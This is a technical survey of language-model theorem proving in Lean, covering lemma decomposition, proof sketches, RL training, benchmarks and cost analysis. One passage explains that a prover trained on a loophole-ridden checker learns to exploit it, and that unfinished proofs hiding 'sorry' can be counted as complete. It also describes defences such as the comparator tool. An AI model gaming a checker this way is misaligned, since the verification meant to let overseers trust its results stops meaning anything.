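# Breaking Formal Proofs into Lemmas: Prompted and Trained Decomposition in Automated Theorem Proving

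## Formal proofs, language-model provers and sketches

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. In much current work, a large language model writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program, called a proof assistant, checks it. Most of these systems use Lean. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the main alternatives.

Mathematicians usually prove a hard theorem by first proving smaller claims, called lemmas or subgoals, and then deriving the theorem from them. Language models also prove more hard theorems when they work through lemmas. Prompting a general-purpose model for lemmas works well enough that many systems rely on it. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to propose lemmas. The model makes many attempts, and training shifts it towards the ones that earned a higher reward. Researchers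 do not yet know whether this teaches a model to choose better lemmas.

### What a proof assistant checks

A user of a proof assistant writes a theorem in its formal language, along with a proof that the software can follow. Lean turns every proof into a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that term against the rules of the logic. Mistakes elsewhere in the system therefore do little harm. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in Lean's proof-writing commands can at worst cause a confusing error message. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's checker, adds that anyone who wants to believe a proof can ignore how it was found and rely on the kernel alone. A language model that guesses a lot can therefore be useful even if 99 in 100 of its proofs fail, because the kernel rejects the failures.

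The kernel can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. For example, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover found 28 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, whose Lean version did not match the English one.

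The kernel's check makes a good training signal because it is automatic and needs no reference proof. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) note in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* that a computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time, while no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A developer can therefore sample thousands of attempts at a theorem that nobody has yet proved formally and use the kernel to select which ones to learn from.

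However, if the proof check has a loophole, a proof that exploits it earns the same reward as a real one, and training will teach the model to exploit it. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones and recommends a tool named comparator for both. Comparator matches the statement and its definitions against a trusted copy, rejects any axiom outside a permitted list, and can recheck the proof with several independently written kernels.

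### Tactics, "have" and "sorry"

People and models usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands that change the proof state. The proof state is a list of goals, each with a statement to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Some tactics automate many steps. For example, `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `decide` can settle a finite question by brute force.

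The `have` tactic introduces an intermediate statement. Imperial College London's teaching page *have* compares it to writing "I now claim that" in the middle of a proof. This adds one goal, because the claim needs its own proof. The rest of the argument may use the claim as an assumption.

The `sorry` tactic closes any goal without proving it. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* says it is meant for stubbing out incomplete parts of a proof while keeping the skeleton syntactically correct. Isabelle has an equivalent keyword with the same name. When a proof uses `sorry`, Lean gives a warning and records an axiom, `sorryAx`, which appears when a command lists the axioms behind a theorem. This record matters for automated pipelines because Lean's editor can show its double check mark beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even though a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. A pipeline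 that looks only at the final theorem can therefore count an unfinished proof as finished.

### An example: 6 divides n³ − n

Take the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. Since 6 = 2 × 3, a natural plan is to prove that 2 divides n³ − n, prove that 3 divides it, and combine the two. In Lean the plan looks like this:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  -- the lemmas, with their proofs left blank
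  have h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  -- the assembly proof
  have hc : IsCoprime (2 : ℤ) 3 := ⟨-1, 1, by norm_num⟩
  have h6 : (6 : ℤ) = 2 * 3 := by norm_num
  rw [h6]
  exact hc.mul_dvd h2 h3
```

The vertical bar means "divides". The two lines that end in `sorry` are the lemmas, and the remaining lines are the assembly proof, which derives the theorem from them. The assembly proof needs the fact that 2 and 3 are coprime. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines this as the existence of numbers a and b with 2a + 3b = 1, and a = −1 and b = 1 satisfy the equation. The last line applies a library theorem that LeanSearch's *Mathlib.RingTheory.Coprime.Basic* lists as `IsCoprime.mul_dvd`. By this theorem, if x and y are coprime and both divide z, then xy divides z. Coprimality is necessary because, for example, 2 and 4 both divide 4 but their product,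 8, does not.

The lemmas still need proofs. The number n³ − n is divisible by 2 because it equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, at least one of which is even. For the other lemma, Girardi's *Class Example using DA for Cases* splits the argument by the remainder of n on division by 3. One of the three factors is always a multiple of 3: n if the remainder is 0, n − 1 if it is 1, and n + 1 if it is 2.

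Lean users commonly write sketches like this. In a Lean forum post, *A simple number theory problem to practice lean basics*, Smith (2025) sketched a proof that 42 divides n⁷ − n, with `have` lemmas for divisibility by 2, 3 and 7 and a `sorry` in several of the gaps. Another user, Kenny Lau, replied with a proof of a few lines that checks every remainder modulo 42. The same method would prove the n³ − n theorem, so a modern prover does not need to split it. The theorem is still a useful example because every part of the split is easy to see.

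A *decomposition* is a set of proposed lemmas together with an assembly proof that assumes them. A *sketch* is a decomposition in a formal language with the lemma proofs left blank, like the code above. The *decomposer* is the model that proposes the lemmas, and the *prover* is the model that proves a given statement. One model can play both roles.

Dong and colleagues trained a model to propose and prove lemmas in Isabelle. They distinguish two senses in which a decomposition of a theorem T into lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ can be correct.

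- The decomposition is *locally correct* if the checker accepts the assembly proof of T once L₁, …, Lₖ count as known facts.
- It is *globally correct* if, in addition, every one of L₁, …, Lₖ has a proof.

Only global correctness establishes that T is a theorem. If lemmas have lemmas of their own, the whole proof forms a tree, and every node must pass the proof checker. A lemma proof from one attempt's tree can fill a gap in another's.

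The sketch for n³ − n is locally correct, and becomes globally correct when real proofs replace both `sorry`s. Suppose the decomposer had proposed "4 divides n³ − n" in place of "2 divides n³ − n". Since 4 and 3 are coprime, the two lemmas would imply divisibility by 12 and hence by 6, and a suitable assembly proof would check. But the new lemma is false for n = 2, where n³ − n = 6, so this decomposition is locally correct but can never become globally correct. A decomposition can also fail because its lemmas are provable but too weak. If the only lemma is that 2 divides n³ − n, the prover can easily prove it, but an assembly proof that uses nothing else cannot show divisibility by 6.

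### Steps, whole proofs and lemmas

A step-by-step prover shows the model the current proof state and asks for the next tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state, while a search algorithm keeps many partial proofs and picks which to extend. This exposes a bad step immediately, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to read a new, often long proof state at every step, and most of the steps it generates are wasted. Dong and colleagues put the compute used to train one such system, with 600 million parameters, at more than 1,000 GPU-days, against fewer than 36 for their own 7-billion-parameter model, which writes proofs without this kind of search. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in many ways besides search.

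In whole-proof generation, the model writes the complete proof in one output, and the checker runs once at the end. Attempts are independent and easy to run in parallel, but a single bad line makes the whole proof fail. Whole-proof and step-by-step provers had similar results in early 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. BFS-Prover, a step-by-step model with 7 billion parameters, had solved 70.83% of the test problems, and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill, a whole-proof model of the same size, had solved 70.8%. Their sample counts are hard to compare because BFS-Prover samples single steps and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill samples complete proofs.

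In lemma-based proving, the decomposer first writes a sketch, and the checker tests the assembly proof. The prover then works on each lemma separately, either step by step or by writing whole proofs, so a failure on one lemma does not discard the proofs of the others. Good whole proofs often contain `have` statements too, but lemma-based proving has a stage at which the lemmas are stated without proofs and the system can attempt, reject or replace them one at a time.

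### How developers train provers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate accepted proofs. These proofs are scarce, so developers often use *expert iteration* to have the model produce more. In each round, the current model attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and the proofs that pass the checker are added to the fine-tuning data for the next model.

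Expert iteration trains a model only to imitate its successes, while reinforcement learning can also push the model away from its failures. The most common reward in reinforcement learning for provers is an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the checker accepts the finished proof and 0 if it does not.

Several of these projects use an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each theorem the model samples a group of proofs, and the algorithm scores each proof against the rest of its group. In the standard form, a proof with reward rᵢ gets the score

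Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training makes proofs with positive scores more likely and proofs with negative scores less likely. The group average does the work of the separate "critic" model that the older method PPO needs. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems in every iteration. If 4 of the 32 pass, each of those scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If none passes, every reward equals the average and the group teaches the model nothing. For this reason they restricted training to problems that were hard for the fine-tuned model but still within its reach. With an outcome reward alone, a theorem that the model never proves contributes no signal, however good some of its lemmas were.

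### Pass@k and the benchmarks

The usual measure of a prover is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this chance is about 28% with 32 attempts and nearly 100% with 1,024. Real scores rise more slowly because some problems remain unsolved however often the model tries. In figures that Ren and colleagues collected, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill scored 52.5% on miniF2F with one attempt, 63.1% with 32 and 70.8% with 1,024. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its k. Scores for lemma-based provers are even harder to interpret, because a single "attempt" may contain hundreds of calls to a model.

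Three benchmarks recur in this work:

- **miniF2F** has 488 formal problem statements, drawn from competitions such as the AMC, the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad and from a dataset of school mathematics, in equal validation and test halves of 244.
- **PutnamBench** consists of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, translated by hand into formal languages including Lean.
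- **Verina** has 189 programming tasks in Lean, and its proof portion asks for a proof that a given piece of code meets its formal specification.

PutnamBench grew from 640 problems in the original paper, *PutnamBench* (2024), to 672 by August 2026, and Ren and colleagues tested on 658. Any count of solved problems should therefore be given with the total.

The best systems have now solved nearly all of these benchmarks. *Ax-Prover* (2025) already describes miniF2F as saturated. Logical Intelligence reports that its system Aleph had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 25, 2026, with an average of about 18 lemmas or theorems per proof and an average cost of about $74. Scores on Verina rose even faster. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *VERINA* that the best general-purpose model of the time, OpenAI's o3, proved 4.9% of the specifications in one attempt, and that the best specialised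 prover managed 11.2%. In December of that year, Shanker (2025) announced in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that Harmonic's system, Aristotle, had reached 96.8%. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* breaks this figure down into 160 specifications proved and 23 disproved, so it counts tasks resolved either way. A later chart in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* puts Aleph at 100% on Verina.

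An absolute score on any of the three tests means little without its date. To judge the effect of training, it is more useful to compare a trained model with the same model before training, on the same problems and with the same budget. Harder tests are also appearing. Lean's leaderboard, lean-eval, collects problems that its organisers hoped would be mostly beyond public models at launch, and it checks every submission with comparator.

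## Why splitting a proof saves search

A prover that works on lemmas separately keeps each proof it finds while it searches for the others. A short calculation shows how much search this can save and when it saves none.

### The basic saving

Suppose a proof has m parts, and the model writes each part correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A whole proof is then correct with probability pᵐ, so the model needs about 1/pᵐ attempts on average. If each part is a separate lemma, the model needs about 1/p attempts per lemma, or m/p in total.

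Suppose a proof has m = 5 parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2. Sampling whole proofs then takes 1/p^m = 3,125 attempts on average, because all five parts must succeed in the same attempt. Proving the parts as separate lemmas takes m/p = 25 attempts on average, five for each lemma.

Splitting an easy theorem takes more attempts than proving it whole. With five parts and p = 0.8, a whole proof takes about 3 attempts on average and the lemmas take about 6, because five lemmas need at least five attempts while a whole proof may succeed on the first. The two methods take the same number of attempts at p ≈ 0.67 with five parts and at p ≈ 0.77 with ten. This is a reason to try a direct proof first and turn to lemmas only if it fails.

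Counting attempts understates the compute that whole proofs take, because a whole proof is longer than the proof of one lemma. If it is five times as long, 3 whole proofs are as long as 15 lemma proofs, and splitting requires less output even at p = 0.8. But every call also uses compute to process the problem and reason about it, however short the output, so the true comparison lies somewhere between counting attempts and counting length.

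The figure of 3,125 also assumes that the model throws away every failed proof. If it instead keeps the parts that Lean accepts and rewrites only the rest, it writes each part about five times, or 25 parts in all, the same as with separate lemmas. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system in which a tool replaces the faulty parts of a failed proof with `sorry`, and each gap becomes a new subgoal. Much of the saving therefore comes from keeping correct parts, and a prover that repairs its own proofs can get some of it without a decomposer.

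### What a bad sketch costs

The calculation so far assumes that the right lemmas are known. In practice a decomposer has to propose them, and some of its sketches will contain false lemmas or lemmas that do not imply the theorem. Let q be the chance that a sketch is usable, and assume that a bad sketch uses 25 attempts, the same as a good one. The system then needs an average of 1/q sketches and 25/q attempts.

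| Five parts | Whole proofs | Separate lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, every sketch usable | 3,125 | 25 |
| p = 0.2, 1 sketch in 20 usable | 3,125 | 500 |
| p = 0.2, 1 sketch in 200 usable | 3,125 | 5,000 |
| p = 0.8, every sketch usable | 3 | 6 |

At p = 0.2, splitting saves search if more than 1 sketch in 125 is usable. Whether splitting is worth it on a hard theorem therefore depends on the quality of the decompositions.

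The better the prover, the more often the decomposer must produce a usable sketch for splitting to save search. If p, the chance of proving a lemma in one attempt, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected number of attempts for five lemmas only halves, to 12.5, while the number for a whole proof falls from 3,125 to about 98. Splitting then saves attempts only if more than about 1 in 8 sketches is usable. A decomposer that helped a weak prover can therefore waste computation with a stronger one on the same theorem.

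The number of calls wasted on a bad sketch depends on how soon the system rejects it. If a check could reject every bad sketch after a single call, the search at q = 1/200 would take about 224 calls instead of 5,000. Testing the assembly proof before working on the lemmas catches some bad sketches early. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-verification system in which this test rejected between 45% and 59% of proposed decompositions, depending on the benchmark. However, a sketch with a false lemma can still pass, and the prover may then use its whole budget trying to prove that lemma.

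Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, studied when to give up. Their system proves the theorem from the assumed lemmas first, and then works only on the lemmas that this proof used. After at least two failures on a target, a small statistical model estimates the chance that one more attempt will succeed. Its inputs are the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are to one another, and how varied Lean's error messages are. The system continues if

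estimated chance of success − λ × estimated cost > 0,

where λ sets how much the user cares about cost. Otherwise it discards the whole breakdown and asks for a new one.

This rule cut the cost by 28.2% on average compared with a fixed number of attempts per target. The test simulated the rule's decisions on pre-generated proof attempts for 85 PutnamBench problems. A larger model from the same family as the prover tested had reportedly solved all 85, so the test provides little evidence about problems that are out of reach, where giving up early might save the most.

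### Prover Agent's theorems

*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned the basic argument into theorems. Its system combines a general reasoning model, a prover and Lean. It first tries to prove the target theorem directly and repairs the best failed attempt using Lean's error messages. If that fails, the reasoning model proposes lemmas in ordinary language, another model translates them into Lean, and the prover tries to prove each one. The prover then tries the target theorem again with the proved lemmas in its prompt.

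These lemmas can be special cases or other facts that might suggest a strategy. They do not have to form a sketch, and the system drops any that it cannot prove.

**Number of trials.** Suppose the theorem rests on m facts, and the prover gets fact j right with probability pⱼ. Each lemma covers a separate group of facts. Let δ be the accepted chance of failing to prove the theorem, δ_L the accepted chance of failing on any one lemma, and r the chance that the prover combines the lemmas correctly. A direct proof then takes at most about

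ln(1/δ) × ∏ 1/pⱼ

attempts, with the product running over all the facts. With lemmas, the expected number is at most the sum of two costs:

- **Proving the lemmas:** ln(1/δ_L) × ∑ (∏ 1/pⱼ), where each product covers the facts in one lemma and the sum runs over the lemmas.
- **Writing the final proof:** ln(1/δ)/r × (∏ 1/pⱼ over facts that no lemma covers) × ∏ [(1 − δ_L) + δ_L ∏ 1/pⱼ], where the last product has one bracket per lemma.

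The brackets account for lemmas that the prover failed to prove, whose facts it must establish inside the final proof. With five facts at p = 0.2, one lemma for each, both accepted failure rates at 5%, and r = 0.5, the direct route takes about 9,400 attempts and the lemma route at most about 90, still about a hundredfold gap. Both numbers are higher than in the basic calculation, mainly because they are budgets for 95% success rather than averages.

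A further theorem gives a threshold such that, if every pⱼ is below it, using lemmas takes no more attempts than a direct proof. This matches the finding that splitting helps on hard theorems. However, Baba and colleagues state the theorem with one threshold for every choice of δ and δ_L, and only a threshold of zero could work for all of them, because the number of attempts needed to prove the lemmas grows without limit as δ_L approaches zero. A weaker version holds for fixed failure rates and n lemmas, none of which covers every fact. In that case, a positive threshold exists if δ_Lⁿ < r, meaning that the chance that all the lemmas fail is smaller than the chance of combining them correctly.

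**Best partition.** For a fixed number of lemmas covering the same facts, the search takes the fewest attempts when the lemmas are equally hard. With four facts and p = 0.2, two lemmas of two facts each take 25 + 25 = 50 attempts, while a split into three facts and one takes 125 + 5 = 130. The theorem does not determine how many lemmas to use. Four lemmas would take only 20 attempts, but the formula keeps r constant, and in practice a longer list may be harder to combine.

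**Finding a strategy.** The last theorem covers lemmas that serve as hints about which proof strategy to use. It assumes, but does not show, that the prover makes good use of these hints, correctly updating its guess about the strategy after seeing which lemmas hold. The chance of success in one attempt is then at least r′ × exp(−H + I), where r′ is the lowest chance of success with the right strategy, H is the initial uncertainty (entropy) about the strategy, and I is the information that the lemmas give about it. With eight equally likely strategies, the guaranteed chance is r′/8 without lemmas, and lemmas that rule out half of the strategies raise it to r′/4.

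### How well the assumptions hold

The largest savings require the parts to succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all the parts depend on one idea, which the model finds in one attempt out of five, and that it gets every part right once it has the idea. Each part still succeeds with probability 0.2, but a whole proof now takes 5 attempts on average, while five separate lemmas still take 25. Real proofs probably lie between this case and full independence, so the true saving on a five-part proof could be far below 125-fold.

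Repeated attempts at the same theorem are not independent draws from a known probability. Baba and colleagues found that direct proving without repair stopped improving after about 80 attempts. Li and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, and BFS-Prover-V2, which searches step by step, stopped improving well before 1,024 attempts on all three of their benchmarks. Some theorems seem practically impossible for a model to prove in one piece, and for these no realistic number of whole-proof attempts can match splitting the proof, even if the split uses a lot of compute.

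Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested something close to the product rule. They took 75 inequalities, copied each with new variable names, and multiplied or added the original and the copy. A person who can prove the original can prove the combined version by repeating the proof. On problems based on the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill solved 80% of the originals but only 44% of the doubled versions, with 3,200 attempts per problem.

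A drop like this is consistent with independence. If a model proves the original in 1% of attempts, it will almost certainly succeed within 3,200. Under independence, it proves the doubled version in 0.01% of attempts and has about a 27% chance of success in the same budget. Another test by Zhao and colleagues is a stronger challenge to the case for splitting. They put the formal proof of the original inequality in the prompt, and every model still did poorly. The models apparently had trouble combining parts even when they already had the proof of one. In Prover Agent's formula, this means r can be low, which makes lemmas less useful.

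The formula also assumes that extra lemmas do no harm, so a fact that no lemma covers is as easy to prove with ten lemmas in the prompt as with none. Older work on search-based provers, which do not use language models, gives reasons to doubt this. *Cooperation between Top-Down and Bottom-Up Theorem Provers* (2011) points out that lemmas shorten proofs but also add redundant routes, and that the prover must test at every step which lemmas apply. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014), adding lemmas raised the success rate only up to a point, and adding all of them gave the weakest results.

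It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which do not test every lemma at every step. But adding lemmas had at least one direct drawback in Baba and colleagues' experiments. They fixed the total length of prompt and output, so each proved lemma in the prompt left less room for the output. With only three lemmas per theorem, the effect was probably small.

The basic calculation assumes that the lemmas are equally difficult. Suppose instead that four of the five lemmas each have a 0.8 probability of success per attempt, and the fifth is so hard that proving the whole theorem at once still takes 3,125 attempts on average. Proved separately, the hard lemma takes 1,280 attempts and the other four take about 5 in total. Splitting then reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 2.4, compared with 125 when the lemmas are equally difficult.

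Baba and colleagues give an example of such a lopsided split. The theorem was that n! < nⁿ⁻¹ for every n ≥ 3. The system proposed three lemmas: the case n = 3, the inequality nⁿ⁻¹ < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹, and the inequality n! < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹. The prover proved the first two immediately but failed on the third, which is only slightly weaker than the theorem.

The system still proved the theorem. After seeing the case n = 3, the prover quickly settled on induction, and its final proof reused a technique from the second lemma. The lemmas helped the prover find a strategy, a benefit that the calculation with m and p leaves out. Across the theorems that the system proved with the help of lemmas, 42% of the lemmas served as subgoals after small changes, 50% served only as special cases or sources of technique, and none appeared in the final proof unchanged. These percentages could come from as few as 12 lemmas,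 so they are only a rough guide.

### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Some experiments use the same model for direct proving and decomposition, so a better model cannot explain the decomposing system's advantage. These experiments still do not isolate the effect of decomposition, because the systems also differ in computation and feedback.

In Prover Agent, the lemma stage added little on miniF2F. With Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, the system solved 85.7% of the test problems in its first 100 attempts, which included direct proofs and repairs. After the lemma stage and a second round on the theorem, the score was 86.5% with 260 total attempts, a gain of two problems out of 244. The gain was also two problems with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and three with both provers together.

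More direct attempts might not have produced the same gain, since Goedel-Prover-V2 alone reached only 85.7% with 512 attempts. But a difference of two problems is too small to be conclusive, and miniF2F had few unsolved problems left for lemmas to help with. On the harder PutnamBench, the lemma stage raised the number of solved problems from 20 to 25 out of 659, while the budget rose from 40 attempts to 110. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved 22 with 128 attempts. The two systems made a similar number of prover attempts, but Prover Agent also used a separate reasoning model.

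The gain was much larger on code verification. Li and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose open-weight model, on Verina without training it further. It solved 20.1% of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% when it proposed lemmas and proved them in a hierarchical search.

The search also had far more computation available. Li and colleagues gave their main whole-proof baselines 128 independent attempts per problem. A single run of the hierarchical search allowed up to 128 decomposition steps, then up to 128 rounds of proof and repair on each of up to 32 lemmas. That is more than 4,000 possible outputs, although a 30-minute limit per problem may have kept the real number lower. The search also returned Lean's error messages to the model and tested lemmas for counterexamples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not match compute. Goedel-Prover-V2 and BFS-Prover-V2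 plateaued early, which suggests that extra samples alone would not have closed the gap, but Li and colleagues did not show this for GPT-OSS-120B or for whole proofs with repair.

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), compared decomposition with a baseline that could repair its proofs. Both methods used GPT-5.3 Codex on 26 Lean programming tasks that an initial run had failed to solve. Direct proving with five rounds of repair solved 12 tasks (46.2%), while the full scaffold, the program that organises the calls to the model, solved 18 (69.2%).

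In one case, direct repair failed to prove that a program joins two arrays correctly. The scaffold succeeded by splitting the claim into facts about the length of the result, the entries from the left array and the entries from the right array, proving each one, and combining them.

The full scaffold made 3,231 model calls, about 20 times as many as direct repair, and cost about seven times as much. It also had a "proof reviser", a model that decides whether to keep repairing a proof, split it further or abandon it. Tan's intermediate versions help to separate these ingredients:

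| Method | Solved, of 26 | Model calls | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proving with repair | 12 | 159 | $18.85 |
| Shallow decomposition without a strong repair loop | 7 | 4,204 | $57.59 |
| Shallow decomposition with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $97.58 |
| Recursive decomposition | 11 | 5,962 | $101.65 |
| Recursive decomposition, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 | $154.15 |
| Recursive repair with tools for the lemmas | 17 | 3,194 | $43.51 |
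| Full scaffold with proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 | $132.69 |

Shallow decomposition without strong repair did worse than direct repair, despite making 26 times as many calls. Adding repair doubled its score. Shallow decomposition with repair solved 2 more tasks than direct repair, using 31 times as many calls, and this comparison is the closest thing to a test of decomposition itself. The larger gain, to 17 or 18 tasks, came with changes in how the system allocated its budget.

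*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) finds that letting a model revise its proof repeatedly is the biggest factor in performance, and that revision alone beats many more complicated systems. Comparing decomposition with revision to whole-proof generation without revision will therefore give decomposition too much credit.

Tan's results on other tasks were weaker. Tan took 42 tasks from Verina that simpler methods had failed to solve. Recursive decomposition with tools and the reviser solved 7 of them, at about $43 per success, but Tan reports no direct-repair run with a matching budget on them. On 30 tasks from Dalek-Bench, a benchmark that Tan built from the verification of a cryptography library, direct repair solved 3 and direct repair with tools solved 5. Plain direct repair used 142 model calls, while the recursive scaffold had used 2,084 and solved 2 tasks in a run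 that was still incomplete. Tan attributes this to decompositions that used up the budget without producing intermediate proofs that the system could repair.

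## How prompted decomposition works

A prompted system uses language models without further training. Its developers write the prompts and a scaffold that passes text between the models and the proof assistant. Any gain comes from the prompts, the scaffold, extra computation or a better model. A trained decomposer has to improve on these systems to be worth training.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

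*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic pipeline, using Isabelle. A language model first drafts an informal proof in ordinary mathematical language. Given a second prompt with a few worked examples, a model then turns the draft into a sketch, which is a formal proof with gaps. An automated prover tries 11 standard tactics on each gap and, if those fail, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to conventional theorem provers.

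One example is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the claim follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states these steps as lemmas, includes the matching sentence of the draft as a comment beside each one, and leaves the algebra to the automated prover.

The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. With sketches, it solved 38.9% when Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, wrote the drafts, and 39.3% when people wrote them. Human drafts led to one more solved problem than model drafts, but the system also made 100 sketches from each human draft and only one from each of the 100 model drafts per problem.

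Jiang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The full system, using human drafts, scored 39.3%. Without a draft, the score fell to 34.0%. Without the automated prover, it fell to 30.3%, because the model had to write every detail itself. Leaving the details to the prover therefore helped more than having a draft.

Zhao, Li and Kong (2023), in *Decomposing the Enigma*, kept this pipeline but replaced the informal proofs in the prompt's examples with lists of subgoals, which they refined over 15 rounds with ChatGPT and a proof checker. They also trained a small model to choose and order the examples, since fewer than five fit in the prompt on average. The subgoals raised the score on miniF2F from the earlier 38.9% to 44.3%, and the better selection of examples raised it to 45.5%.

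The right baseline is 38.5%, the system's score with ChatGPT but neither change, because the 38.9% came from different language models. Subgoals alone added 5.8 points to that baseline, and example selection alone added 2.1. When subgoals were already in use, selection added only 1.2 points, or about three problems.

By 2025, the best prompted systems solved more than 99% of the miniF2F test problems in Lean. Much of this progress came from better models, but a better general-purpose model was not enough without a scaffold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved only 49.1% when it wrote whole Lean proofs, even with 16,384 independent attempts per problem.

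### The pipeline step by step

Draft, Sketch, and Prove makes a single pass. If the automated prover cannot fill even one gap, the whole sketch fails. Later systems can correct the sketch, check the lemmas and split hard lemmas further.

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe a fairly complete version of the modern pipeline. Their system, Hilbert, combines a general-purpose "reasoner" with a specialised Lean prover, Lean itself and a search engine for Mathlib. It works as follows:

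1. The prover tries the theorem directly, four times. The system continues only if all four proofs fail.
2. The reasoner writes five search queries, and the search engine returns five Mathlib results for each. The reasoner picks the relevant ones and uses them to write an informal proof.
3. The reasoner turns the informal proof into a Lean sketch. Lean checks the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors. The system allows up to four sketches per theorem.
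4. The reasoner rewrites each lemma as a separate theorem and replaces each `sorry` in the sketch with a call to the matching theorem. Lean then checks the lemma statements and the assembly proof together.
5. The prover tries each lemma four times. If it fails, the reasoner judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If the reasoner finds a fault, the system returns to step 2 and includes the fault in the prompt.
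6. If the reasoner finds no fault, it tries to write a short proof of the lemma itself, using Lean's error messages to make corrections.
7. Any lemma that still has no proof goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right. The system can split lemmas in this way up to five levels deep.
8. Once every lemma has a proof, the system joins the proofs to the assembly proof, and Lean checks the result like any other proof. If a lemma remains unproved, the system starts a new decomposition.

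The prover runs first in step 5 because it takes less compute than the reasoner and a valid proof also shows that the lemma is true.

For the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, step 4 would produce something like this:

```lean
theorem two_dvd (n : ℤ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
theorem three_dvd (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry

theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := two_dvd n
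  have h3 : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := three_dvd n
  -- the assembly proof continues as before
```

The prover can now work on `two_dvd` without seeing the rest of the proof. This keeps its prompt short, but the new theorem must include every assumption that the lemma needs. For example, a proof that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd n might use the lemma that 8 divides n³ − n. If the extraction drops the assumption that n is odd, the lemma becomes false, since n³ − n = 6 when n = 2.

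Earlier lemmas can also be part of the context. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) shows a proof sketch by GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The first four lemmas set up the usual argument, which multiplies all the primes up to n, adds 1, and shows that any prime factor of the result is larger than n. The fifth lemma is the theorem itself, so if the system extracts it without the first four as assumptions, the prover has to prove the original theorem from scratch.

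### What recent systems change

Three other systems follow much the same pipeline. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Delta Prover, which changes how a failed sketch leads to the next one. Davis's system, also named Gödel's Poetry, changes how the software extracts lemmas. MechMath, first posted as Mechanic, writes a full proof before it chooses any lemmas.

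| System | Main models | Budget | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Prover | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 16,384 calls per problem | 95.9% |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Up to about 11,300 calls per problem | 99.2% |
| Gödel's Poetry | GPT-5 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Up to 32 passes per statement, with 2 corrections each | 90.4% without decomposition |
| MechMath | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 calls per problem | 99.2% |

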